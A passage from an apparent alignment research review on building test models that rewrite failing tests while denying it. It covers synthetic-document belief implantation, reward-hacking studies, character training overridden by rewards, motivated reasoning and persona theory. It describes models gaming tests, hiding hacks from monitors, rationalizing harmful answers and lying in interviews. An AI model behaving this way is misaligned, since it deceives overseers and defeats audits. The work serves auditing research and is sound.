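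SDF can also leave clues that make an auditor's job artificially easy. Slocum and colleagues found that asking models whether they had any surprising beliefs often revealed the implanted claim, probably because the documents used so many words expressing surprise. If an auditor asked the assistant this question, it might answer that it is unusual in never altering tests, and the auditor would then know to investigate whether it alters them. Slocum and colleagues recommend that the documents not present the claim as remarkable.

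SDF also doesn't establish that the implanted belief is real. Smith and colleagues point out that researchers have to verify it in essentially the same way as a belief the model already had, and that the model could still be playing a role.

### Describing good conduct can produce it

Unlike the cake documents, documents about an assistant can change what they describe. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues tested this with a claim very close to the one a builder would use. They generated one set of documents about a world where Claude never reward hacks and another about a world where it often does. Neither set contained demonstrations of hacking. They further trained pretrained models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks with an incentive to cheat.

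Documents describing Claude as never hacking reduced the hacking rate from 4.7% to 3.5% in the largest model of one series, and from 4.1% to 2.9% in a Haiku model. Documents describing it as prone to hacking raised the rates to 9.1% and 7.2%. Among the other models, there was one exception in each direction. Overwriting a test function, the behavior closest to the coding assistant's flaw, was too rare to be informative. After light training on answer format, the Haiku model attempted it in 0.02% of cases without the documents and 0.01% with the "never hacks" set.

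The reductions are fairly small. A reduction of about a quarter would lower the rate at which a coding assistant rewrites tests from 40% to 30%, which is still high enough for a test model. But Hu and colleagues studied mild tendencies that the models already had, and a habit trained in directly could respond differently. They also used far more text, making three passes over the 92 million tokens in their "never hacks" set, while Slocum and colleagues made one pass over about 20 million. Most of the change in hacking came within the first 59 million tokens. A smaller set of documents might therefore implant the belief with less effect on behavior, though nobody has measured how both change as the set grows.

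Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) found much larger effects in *Alignment Pretraining*. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with synthetic documents about AI systems facing high-stakes choices making up about 1% of the training data. They gave the models scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned option. A model trained without the added documents chose the misaligned option 45% of the time. Documents about well-behaved AIs reduced this to 9%, and documents about misbehaving ones raised it to 51%.

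On separate questions that had no matching documents, the good examples still reduced misaligned choices from 40% to 6%, while the bad examples had no effect. The benefit of the good examples persisted after further training as an assistant. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model that had read the good examples made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model that had not. Adding the documents only at the end of pretraining worked nearly as well as adding them throughout.

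These results are less discouraging for a builder than they look, because picking an option in a hypothetical scenario is closer to a self-report than to behavior. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models were too weak for realistic tasks with tools. The documents may have changed what the models say an AI would do more than what they would do themselves, which would be the gap between self-description and behavior that the builder wants.

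OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, gives some support for this. Korbak and colleagues trained versions of a model similar in size to o4-mini on 230,000 of the same documents, about either aligned or misaligned AIs, and then used reinforcement learning on math, coding and other reasoning tasks. On the multiple-choice scenarios, the models still differed in the expected direction, though by less. On agentic tasks, including coding problems that they could pass only by cheating, the average difference disappeared.

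The self-description may also fade. One of OpenAI's chat tests asked the models about their own goals, behavior and preferences, and the two sets of documents again led to similar scores. The documents were stories about AI systems in general, so this is a weak test of whether a detailed claim about a named model would last. But the result does show that a builder can't assume such a claim will survive heavy reinforcement learning.

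Training on text in which models describe themselves can also affect behavior. Tagade and colleagues trained a copy of GPT-4.1 on self-descriptions from GPT-4.1 models with emergent misalignment. The copy became broadly misaligned, at least as much as after training on the original bad examples. A builder should therefore expect any training that changes how a model describes itself to have some effect on its behavior.

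### The nearest published case

As of December 2026, no published model organism appears to combine an implanted false self-description with contrary behavior that persists. *AuditBench* used synthetic documents, but it used them to give models the behaviors that the documents described.

Jose and Stastny (2026) ran the closest experiment, reported in *Shallow Beliefs*, to try to prevent emergent misalignment. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find weaknesses. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, where the model could score highly by exiting before the tests ran or by hardcoding the expected outputs. By the end, models that learned to hack did so nearly 100% of the time.

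Before the reinforcement learning, the model passed tests of belief adapted from Slocum and colleagues, and it judged examples of hacking more favorably than the original model did. Jose and Stastny hoped this belief would keep the model from becoming broadly misaligned when it learned to hack. Telling the model in its prompt that hacking was acceptable prevented this, but the models trained on documents became more misaligned than models that learned to hack without any such preparation. Their overall misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the unprepared models.

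Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents, which were meant to replace an existing association between hacking and misalignment, strengthened it instead. Documents linking hacking to particular ethical views, where there was no such association to overcome, did steer what the model became. So a model can pass many tests of belief even though the belief doesn't control how the model generalizes from later training.

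The implanted belief was that hacking is acceptable, and a model can believe this while knowing that it hacks, so this still falls short of a self-ignorant model. But the code for the training environment is public, so a builder could replace the documents with ones that say Llama never hacks, repeat the reinforcement learning, and question the model before and after.

Hu and colleagues came close to this in a side experiment. They trained models on their synthetic documents, then on helpful conversations, and finally in a simple environment that encouraged reward hacking. Reward hacking increased in every model. Hu and colleagues report how the models behaved and reasoned, but not whether a model trained on documents about a Claude that never hacks still described itself as never hacking.

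### Which to train first

A builder who trains the behavior first can use the documents to change the self-description afterwards. But this second round of training may remove the behavior, possibly for reasons unrelated to what the documents claim. Tagade and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on unpopular aesthetic preferences, after which its average misalignment score was 0.49. They then trained it on one of four harmless datasets. Every dataset lowered the score to between 0.05 and 0.08, including one made up of general-knowledge questions. Other models recovered less completely, but even documents about baking might weaken a trained habit of rewriting tests.

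The model would also be trained on the documents after it had begun to learn about itself. GPT-4o described itself as risk-seeking after training on only a few dozen choices, so the assistant may already expect to rewrite tests. The documents would then have to replace an accurate belief, and Jose and Stastny's results suggest that SDF is less predictable at overriding associations than at adding new ones. Results from GPT-4.1 nano give some reason for optimism, since retraining mostly restored its rating of itself as harmless while its behavior remained harmful.

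Training the model on the documents before training in the behavior keeps the documents from erasing the behavior. The documents are also unlikely to stop the model from learning it, since Tice and colleagues found that good examples in pretraining did not prevent emergent misalignment later. The risk is that the model will update its self-description as it learns to rewrite tests.

The documents might also change what the model learns from the examples of rewriting. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a specification, which describes how a model should behave, and then fine-tuned them on the same examples. The models could end up with different values depending on which specification they had read about. An assistant that has read that it never games tests might learn to treat rewriting a failing test as a legitimate repair. It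 would then deny gaming tests but readily admit to rewriting them. The builder would have changed the model's definition of gaming, but the model would still know what it does.

The third option is to mix documents and behavior examples in a single run. In another experiment, Tagade and colleagues mixed ordinary self-reports into the training on aesthetic preferences. This reduced broad misalignment more than mixing in other harmless data did. When they combined the self-reports with a prompt that explained away the bad examples, the model still learned the unpopular preferences but showed almost no broad misalignment. A narrow flaw such as rewriting tests might therefore be more likely to remain after mixed training than general harmfulness would.

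But a model trained on a mixture could learn its two sources separately, so that it describes an honest assistant when it continues a document and rewrites tests when it works on code. An interview doesn't closely resemble either kind of text, so the model's answers could reflect either one and might change with the wording of the question.

Training on the synthetic documents first is probably the best order to try. The builder can then check that the assistant holds the false belief before adding the flaw, and can stop training early if the assistant learns to rewrite tests before it starts admitting that it does so.

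### An experiment with four versions

To find out what the documents contributed, a builder needs the original model and four trained versions of it. The first version gets only the behavior training, the second gets only the documents, and the third gets both. The fourth also gets both, but its documents name a different model and are otherwise identical. The figures below are invented, and the forecasts are for how often each model would rewrite a failing test.

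| Version | Actual rate | Forecast for itself | Forecast for AI in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 5% | 20% |
| Behavior only | 40% | 25% | 20% |
| Documents only | 7% | 1% | 20% |
| Behavior, and documents about itself | 32% | 2% | 20% |
| Behavior, and documents about another model | 37% | 21% | 20% |

The version with documents about itself rewrites tests 8 points less often than the one with behavior training alone. The version with documents about another model separates two causes of this loss:

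40 − 32 = (40 − 37) + (37 − 32) = 3 + 5.

Three points come from further training on documents of this kind, and five from the claim being about the model itself. The same calculation for the model's forecast about itself is

25 − 2 = (25 − 21) + (21 − 2) = 4 + 19.

In this example, the documents changed the model's self-description much more than its behavior, and most of the change in self-description depended on which model the documents named. The model now understates its own rate by 30 points. If its forecast had fallen as much after it read about another model, it would have learned something about AI systems generally from the documents. If the forecast had fallen with documents alone but not with both kinds of training, learning the behavior would have overwritten the false belief.

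The forecasts alone can't show that the belief is real, so the builder also has to compare how the versions handle practical tests such as the review checklist.

The comparison with another model also guards against side effects of SDF. In *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, probes on Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters separated ordinary true and false statements less clearly after SDF. Training on neutral or truthful conversations didn't have this effect on the 8-billion-parameter model, but training on math problems did, so unfamiliar text may be part of the cause. A probe might therefore give a different reading for "I leave tests alone" simply because the builder used SDF. Comparing two versions of the model trained on nearly identical documents removes most of this problem.

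The version trained on documents about another model is an imperfect control, because documents about other AI systems can change a model's own behavior, as they did in Tice and colleagues' experiments. Some of the effect would then appear in the control, and the comparison would understate the importance of the claim about the self. Training a further version on documents about baking would help measure how much of the effect appears in the control.

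Each version also needs several training runs. Jose and Stastny's scores differed by as much as 0.11 between runs with identical settings and no synthetic documents. With that much variation, one run of each version couldn't reliably detect a 5-point drop in the behavior.

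## Character training followed by rewards for the opposite

Developers already train models in roughly the order that suits a builder of test models. They first use character training to teach a model who it is and how it acts, often from a written constitution. They then use reinforcement learning, in which graders sometimes reward conduct that the constitution forbids. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* attributes current models' misalignment mainly to poor rewards, and adds that character training has not overcome the problem in practice.

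*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) reproduced this conflict in a small model by teaching it five rules and then rewarding it for breaking one of them. The resulting models come closer than Jose and Stastny's to the self-ignorant test model, because the training documents describe the model as never doing what it later learns to do. The paper does not measure how the models describe that behavior afterwards.

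### Five rules, with three reasons for following them

Khursheed and colleagues started from gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. Their constitutions call the model ChatGPT and tell it never to game an evaluation, to be honest, and to avoid helping anyone cause serious harm. They also tell it to favor America and to prefer six listed cheeses, such as Colby, to six others, such as Roquefort. The original model has neither of these two preferences, so they make it easy to check whether the training worked.

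The three versions of the constitution differ in what reason, if any, they give for the rules. One gives none. In another, the rules bind the model because its constitution assigns them. The third derives the other rules from loyalty to America, so that, for example, the model should not help people hurt each other because the world will not adopt American AI that does.

Training had three stages. The researchers began with SDF, using about 13,000 to 14,300 documents for each constitution. Next, they had the original model answer questions with the constitution in its prompt and an instruction to consider the relevant rules. They kept about 2,000 of the answers that followed the rules and fine-tuned the model on them without the constitution in the prompt, so that it learned to act as if the constitution were still there. The last stage was 60 steps of reinforcement learning, in which a judge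 model rewarded answers that were helpful and broke no rule.

Both trained models almost always picked the listed cheese and the American company. When asked why, the model with assigned rules cited its constitution, while the model with the patriotic constitution talked about American jobs and industry. These explanations may be conditioned responses, however, because the judge in the last stage had rewarded both models for giving the reason in their constitution.

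### Learning to give harmful answers

In one experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded the models for answering harmful requests reworded in a particular style and penalized them for answering the same requests in plain form. They then tested the models on 313 new harmful requests. The table shows how often a judge rated the answers to reworded requests as seriously harmful.

| Model | Before | After 60 steps | After 120 steps |
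|---|---|---|---|
| Original gpt-oss-20b | 8% | 82% | 92% |
| Character-trained | At most 1.4% | 60% | 85–91% |
| Character-trained, constitution still rewarded on other prompts | At most 1.4% | 16–32% | 57–73% |

Character training delayed the harmful behavior but had little effect on its final rate. Rewarding models for following the constitution on the other prompts delayed it further, but by step 120 those models still answered most of the reworded requests harmfully.

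The delay did not depend on the rule against harm. Khursheed and colleagues trained a control model on a constitution without that rule, and after 60 steps it gave harmful answers 59% of the time, within the 55–64% range of the models that had the rule. It also almost never answered these requests at the start. That low starting rate may fully explain the delay, since reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that a model sometimes gives.

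### Arguing that the rules do not apply

By the end of this training, the character-trained models preceded 92% of their harmful answers with an argument that their rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original model after the same training. One model dismissed a shiv as "just a small weapon". Another, asked about using stolen credit cards, reasoned that the crime was non-lethal.

These percentages come from a judge model that checked answers for several kinds of excuse, such as claiming that no rule covers the request, that the request is only hypothetical, or that a disclaimer makes the answer acceptable. A different judge agreed closely with it on a sample of 250 answers.

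Part of the difference is that the original model seldom considered whether the request was harmful or should be answered, and often treated it as an ordinary problem. About 86% of the character-trained models' seriously harmful answers called the request harmful or questioned whether to answer it, compared with 24% of the original model's. But even among those answers, the character-trained models narrowed a rule to exclude the request about 72% of the time, compared with 25% for the original.

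A model without character training will also justify its harmful answers if the prompt supplies a justification. In a side experiment, Khursheed and colleagues trained the original model with a different trigger, a paragraph that gave it a reason to answer in full. By the end of training, it cited that reason before 94% of its harmful answers.

*The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) calls this pattern motivated reasoning, a term from psychology for playing up the reasons for a conclusion one already has in mind and playing down the reasons against it. The paper distinguishes this from unfaithful reasoning, in which the written steps do not reflect how the model reached its answer. A model could write down its distorted reasoning accurately and sincerely believe it.

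They used reinforcement learning to teach Llama 3 8B a preference, then gave it a constitution that demanded the opposite, in the prompt rather than through training. One version learned to comply with harmful requests. The others learned to prefer risky or safe options, or immediate or delayed rewards. As training went on, all of them followed the constitution less and, according to a judge model, used more motivated reasoning. One model was told to choose the greatest long-term benefit but took the immediate reward, arguing that it might not need the larger one in a year.

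Howe and Carroll ran each experiment only once. Their main prompt also asked the model for its preferred answer before it worked through the constitution, which encourages it to defend that answer. When they told it to follow the constitution directly, motivated reasoning usually still increased, but less smoothly.

### How the reward could produce the argument

Khursheed and colleagues' judges never saw the reasoning, so nothing rewarded the excuses directly. But reinforcement learning can still strengthen them. The algorithm they used, GRPO, has the model answer the same prompt many times, 16 in this case, and compares the rewards. In its standard form, an answer with reward r gets the score

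A = (r − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are harmful and earn a reward of 1, while the other 12 are refusals and earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each harmful answer scores +1.73 and each refusal scores −0.58. Training then makes everything the model wrote in the harmful answers more likely, including the reasoning, and everything in the refusals less likely.

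The character-trained models had learned to check their rules before answering. When a model decided that a rule applied, it usually refused and lost reward, but when it found an exception, it answered and gained reward. The models could therefore have kept the habit of checking while learning to reach conclusions that favored answering. If so, their arguments for answering were partly conditioned by the rewards.

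Khursheed and colleagues did not test this explanation, but their control model without the harm rule could help test it. If its reasoning contains excuses as often as the other models' reasoning does, the excuses probably come from a general habit of checking rules. They report how often that model gave harmful answers but not how it justified them.

### Learning to cheat on coding tasks

The other experiment is closer to the assistant that rewrites tests. Khursheed and colleagues trained the original model and two of the character-trained models on coding tasks they could pass by cheating. They then gave the models new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so no honest solution could pass. The prompts told the models to stop if they found a faulty test.

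On one set of these tasks, training raised the original model's cheating rate from 3% to 38%. After the same training, the model with assigned rules cheated 52% of the time and the one with the patriotic constitution 13%, but repeated training runs varied so much that this difference may be due to chance. After ordinary training on bug fixes, with the tests protected from editing, the two models cheated 0.5% and 6.4% of the time. Mixing in questions that rewarded following the constitution did not reduce the cheating.

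Some of the trained character remained. On short writing tasks that a model could game, such as a thank-you note scored by counting grateful phrases, the character-trained models still cheated about half as often as the original model. Monitors caught fewer of the character-trained models' hacks on one of the two coding benchmarks, mostly because those models cheated on tasks where cheating is harder to spot.

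The 92% figure applies only to harmful answers, and the paper gives no equivalent for cheating. Colognese and Ward provide some evidence on cheating in *Character training can mitigate reward hacking, but can also make it harder to detect* (2026). They gave models a pro-cheating, neutral or anti-cheating character and then rewarded reward hacking. According to Khursheed and colleagues' account, the anti-cheating models that learned to hack showed more motivated reasoning and more hacks that they never mentioned in their reasoning.

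The unmentioned hacks matter more for building a self-ignorant model, because a model that argues about an act has at least represented it in its reasoning. A model that doesn't mention a hack may be unaware of it, concealing it, or just used to acting without comment.

### Ignorant, mistaken or rationalizing

Suppose the coding assistant has learned from its constitution that it never games evaluations, and then learned from rewards to rewrite failing tests. In its reasoning, it decides that a failing test is out of date and that changing it is maintenance. When asked whether it games evaluations, it answers no.

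The model might not know that it edits tests, or it might know but misunderstand the rule. It might also be rationalizing, meaning it would have edited the test anyway and the argument only makes the edit look acceptable. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Test | Ignorant of the behavior | Mistaken about the rule | Rationalizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask how often it edits failing tests, without mentioning rules | Forecast far too low | Roughly accurate | Roughly accurate, if it is honest |
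| Show it the same edit by another assistant | Calls it gaming | Calls it maintenance | Calls it gaming |
| Add to the rule that editing a failing test is gaming | No clear prediction | Stops editing | Finds another argument |

These explanations can overlap. An assistant that rationalizes an edit during a task knows about that edit at the time, but another instance interviewed in a fresh conversation may not know how often the model does this.

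A simple misunderstanding of the rule does not explain Khursheed and colleagues' harmful-answer results well, because their models continued to refuse the same requests in plain wording. The constitution also says explicitly that rewording does not make a harmful request acceptable, which contradicts one model's argument that the user was only asking for an analysis. The argument about stolen credit cards could more plausibly be an honest mistake, because the rule forbids helping with "crimes that injure others" and a reader could doubt whether fraud counts as injury.

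Forgetting the rule explains few of the models' harmful answers. Khursheed and colleagues made the models begin their reasoning by checking the constitution, and compared this with an opening that only restated the problem. Most of the harmful answers remained. Across 3,458 comparisons, the constitution opening turned an answer into a refusal 524 times and a refusal into an answer 153 times, a net increase in refusals of about 11 percentage points.

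In other cases, a clearer rule can make a large difference. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra model had to show its own ability at chess. Astra used a chess engine in all 20 games and never disclosed this in its final output. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" that required the model to rely on its own thinking, Astra played all five games without the engine and lost them.

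This suggests that Astra had read the original wording as allowing an engine, or at least had exploited its ambiguity. The result does not fully separate a mistake from a rationalization, because a model that needs an excuse may also stop when the excuse is gone. Five games is also a small sample, and the special definition may have led Astra to expect that someone would check. A builder testing the coding assistant should therefore close one loophole at a time and see whether the assistant stops editing or uses another loophole to justify it.

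Howe and Carroll provide the best evidence that models rationalize. Models trained to take risks argued for the gamble under a constitution that called for safety, and models trained to be safe argued for caution under one that called for risk. If the models had just been bad at reading constitutions, their errors should not have matched their earlier rewards so closely.

But a model can still believe an argument that helps it earn reward. If it does, motivated reasoning can lead it to misdescribe itself while having the facts right. For example, an assistant might admit to rewriting tests but regard this as legitimate repair. Such a model could be useful for testing interviews that ask about rule-breaking or good character, but it would reveal its behavior if asked about concrete acts.

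### What nobody asked the models

Before applying the contrary rewards, Khursheed and colleagues asked the models to explain their choices of cheese and company. Afterwards, they measured the models' choices, harmful actions, lying and general ability, but not whether the models expected to give harmful answers or cheat. Howe and Carroll also leave open whether models would report their own motivated reasoning.

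They took their questions about risk and delay from a study by Betley and colleagues, which found that risk-seeking models call themselves bold. After the Llama model argues for a gamble under a cautious constitution, a builder could ask it to describe its attitude to risk. If it called itself bold, its belief about itself would be accurate even though its argument was distorted.

The coding experiment already covers most of the comparison a builder using synthetic documents would need. It lacks only a version trained on a constitution for a different model. Khursheed and colleagues have released their code, so a builder could repeat the training and ask each version how often it would pass a faulty test by special-casing it. If the character-trained model that learned to cheat gave a low forecast, and the original model that learned to cheat gave a higher one, that would suggest the constitution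 had kept the model's self-description from changing to match its behavior.

The constitution might not last long enough to do this. Before the coding training, the two models almost always chose American companies. Even ordinary bug-fixing training reduced this to 60% for the model with assigned rules and 77% for the one with the patriotic constitution. The cheese preference mostly survived, though it fell to 46% in one run that rewarded cheating. A rule against gaming evaluations could fade in the same way, or the model could keep reciting it without expecting to follow it.

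Researchers would also need to check whether a denial is sincere. On a test that pressures models to state things they believe are false, the assigned-rules model lied 19% of the time before the training that rewarded cheating and 29% afterwards. The patriotic model lied 18% of the time before that training and 20% afterwards.

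## Whose belief it is: the model, its assistant persona, or a role

Constitutions and synthetic documents describe a named character, such as Claude or ChatGPT. But the weights that produce this character's words can also produce text in other voices, which may not share its beliefs.

Suppose the coding assistant sincerely says that it leaves failing tests alone. A tester then gives the same network the opening lines of an engineer's report on the assistant's work, and the network completes the report by accurately describing the tests the assistant rewrites. "The model does not know" is then true of the assistant persona, the character that answers users by default, but false of the network, which has the information and uses it when writing as someone else.

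*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares some of the strange mistakes AI assistants make to mistakes in fiction. If a character says that water boils at 50°C, the author may know this is wrong or may believe it too. A test model's sincere denial could have either explanation, and a detection method would have knowledge to find only in the first case.

### The persona selection model

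Marks and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, propose the persona selection model to explain what people are talking to when they use an AI assistant. In pretraining, a language model learns to simulate the people, fictional characters and AI systems in its training text. In one of their example stories, Linda asks David for a job reference without knowing that he wants the same job. To continue the story well, a model has to keep track of what Linda doesn't know. Later training refines one character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished product behaves.

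*The persona selection model* treats this later training as updating on evidence. Pretraining leaves the network with many hypotheses about what the Assistant is like. Each training example pairs a prompt x with an answer y, and strengthens the hypotheses on which the Assistant would give that answer. In symbols,

P(character | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, character) × P(character).

The result is still a range of possible characters, so the prompt can affect which version of the Assistant answers.

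The table applies this to training on examples of rewritten tests, with invented figures.

| Character | Probability before training | Chance of rewriting a failing test | After one example | After two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest engineer | 90% | 1% | 16% | 0.4% |
| Deliberate cheat | 6% | 50% | 55% | 70% |
| Careless engineer who doesn't notice the edits | 4% | 40% | 29% | 30% |

Two examples nearly rule out the honest engineer, but they do little to distinguish the cheat, who would know about the rewriting, from the careless engineer, who wouldn't. If this account is right, a model's self-knowledge depends partly on which character best explains its training data. A builder could try to favor the careless engineer with examples that a cheat would avoid, such as ones that leave the edited test in plain view, but this is untested.

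Marks and colleagues present their model as useful but are unsure how complete it is. They do not claim that the Assistant is one coherent character in every context. They also think the evidence goes against the strictest version of it, in which a trained assistant is still purely a text predictor.

### What else might have the knowledge

If the Assistant does not explain everything the network does, something else in the network could know things the Assistant doesn't. In one extreme view, the network is an agent with its own alien goals that only acts the part of the Assistant. People often draw this as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster, wearing a friendly mask. In the opposite view, the network is like an operating system running a simulation, and only the characters in the simulation have goals.

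Marks and colleagues also describe a middle position, in which training creates a simple mechanism for choosing which character speaks. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob's denial is sincere, even though the network has the information and was trained to withhold it.

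Alternatively, the network might simulate a whole story. Marks and colleagues describe one in which the Assistant is an unwitting sleeper agent. The Assistant would have no plan to betray anyone, so even a perfect account of its beliefs and intentions would not reveal the danger. Builders of self-ignorant models want to create something close to this, but the example remains a thought experiment.

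*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, a research note from spring 2026, turns part of this debate into two hypotheses that make different predictions. On the predictor view, the network predicts what the Qwen3 character would do, given that character's beliefs and values, so it would reproduce the character's mistakes even when it had better information. On the just-persona view, the trained model is the character. It uses all the network's information to pursue the character's values, and there is no separate predictor that could have more.

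If the predictor view is right, a builder who teaches the network that the assistant is unaware of its behavior could make the assistant act unaware. If the just-persona view is right, the assistant would instead learn about its behavior from the same training.

An experiment by Marks and colleagues is evidence against the idea that a trained network is a neutral predictor. They wrote a user message offering Claude Sonnet 4.5 a task it likes if a coin lands heads and one it dislikes if the coin lands tails, then cut the message off just before the result. Claude continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the pretrained model typically gave both results about equal probability.

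Claude was completing the user's words, so the Assistant's preferences had affected text outside its own voice. The network itself may have acquired those preferences, or the Assistant's traits may have carried over to other characters. If false self-beliefs carry over in the same way, other characters may repeat the assistant's denial even though the network has learned about the behavior.

### Teaching Qwen3 that Qwen3 is wrong

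*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* used SDF to teach the model claims of the form "Qwen3 believes X, even though X is false". In one case, X was that the enzyme complex pyruvate dehydrogenase does not need lipoic acid. The researchers generated about 20,000 documents for each claim, averaging 1,000 tokens, and mixed in twice as many ordinary web pages. They trained a rank-64 adapter on this text for one pass. None of the documents showed Qwen making the mistake.

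They then compared four system prompts and a condition with no system prompt. One prompt told the model that it was Qwen3, a longer one did the same in the style of a commercial product, a third told it that it was Claude, and a fourth asked it to role-play Qwen3. In each of the five conditions, the model answered 16 questions four times each, half about what Qwen believes and half about the fact itself.

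The model accepted under every prompt that Qwen makes this mistake. It made the mistake itself more often when told that it was Qwen, and most often when asked to role-play Qwen. In one pair of answers, which the researchers chose for contrast, the model answered correctly when prompted as Claude, but when prompted as Qwen it said the enzyme complex works without lipoic acid and invented a mechanism to explain how.

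The effect was smaller when the false belief could hurt someone. One set of documents described Qwen as wrongly believing that nickel carbonyl, a highly toxic compound, forms only under industrial conditions. The model adopted this belief less than the claim about lipoic acid, and it adopted very little of other dangerous claims, such as that laundry pods are safe to eat. But harmfulness does not explain every result. A harmless claim about hemoglobin also had little effect, and the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from space appeared as often under the Claude prompt as under the Qwen prompts.

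The researchers also put the documents in the prompt instead of training on them, up to 30,000 tokens at a time. The model accepted that Qwen held the false belief but did not adopt the belief. This setup was artificial because a user sent the model documents about itself and then asked a related question.

A separate experiment tested whether the persona could be unaware of facts that the network had learned. The researchers trained the model on true facts about events in late 2024 and 2025, and on documents saying that Qwen3's knowledge stops in October 2024. They then asked the model about those events.

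| System prompt | Refused to answer |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Claude | 2% |
| Short Qwen prompt | 5% |
| Long Qwen prompt | 6% |
| Role-play as Qwen | 17% |

Before the training, the model refused 36% to 56% of the time. Learning the facts therefore removed most of the refusals, even when the model had also learned that Qwen should not know them.

The researchers concluded that the model behaves to some extent like a predictor but is mostly well described as just Qwen3. They considered this a negative result because they had thought it plausible that the model would adopt the false beliefs much more strongly.

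Even the small effect may not support the predictor view. The model may treat a prompt saying it is Qwen as an instruction to play Qwen as described, and the prompt that explicitly asked for role-play had the largest effect. The researchers suggest training the identity into the model and then testing it without a system prompt. The effect may have been weaker for harmful claims because they conflict with the model's own values, or because safety training made dangerous statements unlikely in any role. One commenter proposed testing harmless traits that developers have little reason to suppress, such as favorite colors.

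Documents that state "the assistant believes it leaves tests alone, but it actually rewrites them" look like a poor choice for someone building a test model. They contain the fact the assistant is supposed not to know, and Qwen repeated the corresponding fact under every prompt. An interviewer who asked the assistant about its known errors would probably be told about the rewriting. Documents that present the false description as true avoid this problem.

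Reasoning may also weaken a belief that depends on the persona. Without a chain of thought, the Qwen-prompted model showed the false belief by step 500 of training, but with one it took more than 3,000 steps to reach the same score.

### Different policies for different characters

Betley and colleagues found that a network can learn separate facts about how different characters behave, but does not always keep those facts separate. After they trained GPT-4o to take risks, it described both itself and other people, including "my friend Lucy", as more risk-seeking, though the effect was weaker for other people. Adding examples in which six other people made ordinary choices almost eliminated the effect on other people, even those not in the new examples, while the model still described itself as risk-seeking.

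In a second experiment, they trained GPT-4o to play Make Me Say using one secret word when acting as itself and another when told to simulate "Quanta-Lingua", a made-up name. Afterwards, the model could identify both words and usually assign them correctly. When asked whether it or Quanta-Lingua was more likely to steer a conversation toward a given word, it gave the right answer an average probability of 0.82.

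Models could earn part of that score by knowing about only one of the two characters, so Betley and colleagues replaced each in turn with a tempting false name, such as "RingBot" for the word "ring". The models gave the correct answer a probability of 0.40 when it was Quanta-Lingua, but only 0.18 when it was "you". Untrained GPT-4o scored 0.01 in both cases. Betley and colleagues suspect that models learn about themselves less easily because they have preconceptions about themselves but none about Quanta-Lingua.

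This could help a builder, since the assistant's existing beliefs about itself may interfere with learning accurate information about its behavior. It could also help an auditor. If the network learns about others more easily than about itself, asking about the assistant in the third person, or under another name, may get a more accurate answer than asking it about itself. But the auditor would have to know which name to use. Betley's models could not produce the name "Quanta-Lingua" unless it was in the prompt.

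### Whether a role changes what the network treats as true

A character can also state a false belief while the network still represents the claim as false. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this with 15 historical personas, ten of them real people such as Darwin. They collected false claims that the character would have believed, such as that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether, and compared them with false claims on similar topics that the character would have rejected.

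They used truth probes, scaled so that 0 was the average score for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. They also adapted two of Slocum and colleagues' tests to check whether the model stood by a claim when challenged and whether it used the claim in its reasoning.

Prompting and in-context examples changed what models said but had little effect on how they represented the truth. The table gives the results for three kinds of training on Llama 3.3 70B. The first used 300 answers written in character. The second, Open Character Training, used a short constitution for each character, followed by the character's descriptions of itself. The third used bad medical advice, which caused emergent misalignment.

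| Training | Shift of false claims toward "true" | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The models trained on in-character answers identified themselves as the character 98% of the time, but they usually gave up the character's false beliefs when challenged, often while staying in the role. They stood by true claims from the character's era 65% of the time, so they were not simply giving in to every challenge.

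The comparison with emergent misalignment looks more direct in the table than it is. The emergent misalignment claims were about different subjects, and the +0.28 comes from the two categories that shifted most, denial of historical atrocities and endorsement of people who committed them. Neutral claims barely shifted. Sturgeon and colleagues report the +0.12 in one place as an overall shift and in another as a difference between two kinds of claim, measured at a different layer.

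The probes might be detecting how plausible or coherent a claim is rather than whether the model believes it. Models were still more likely to stand by claims with higher scores, doing so about 7% of the time when the score was one standard deviation below average and about 27% of the time when it was one standard deviation above. The correlation was weak (0.21), so a probe score for a single denial would be weak evidence.

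*In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, by Berczi, Kim and colleagues, takes a somewhat different view of fine-tuning. They borrow the philosopher David Chalmers's distinction between playing a character and having "realized" it. Their early experiments suggest that models usually just play characters created by examples in the prompt, but realize characters created by fine-tuning to a greater degree. Both groups find that prompting has shallow effects, so they disagree mainly about how much light fine-tuning adds.

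None of these studies measured a model's beliefs about its own conduct. Still, fine-tuning a model on a few hundred cheerful answers from an assistant that never touches tests may similarly produce a role whose claims the network does not treat as true. Deeper character training or SDF is more likely to affect the network's own representation.

### Three standards of not knowing

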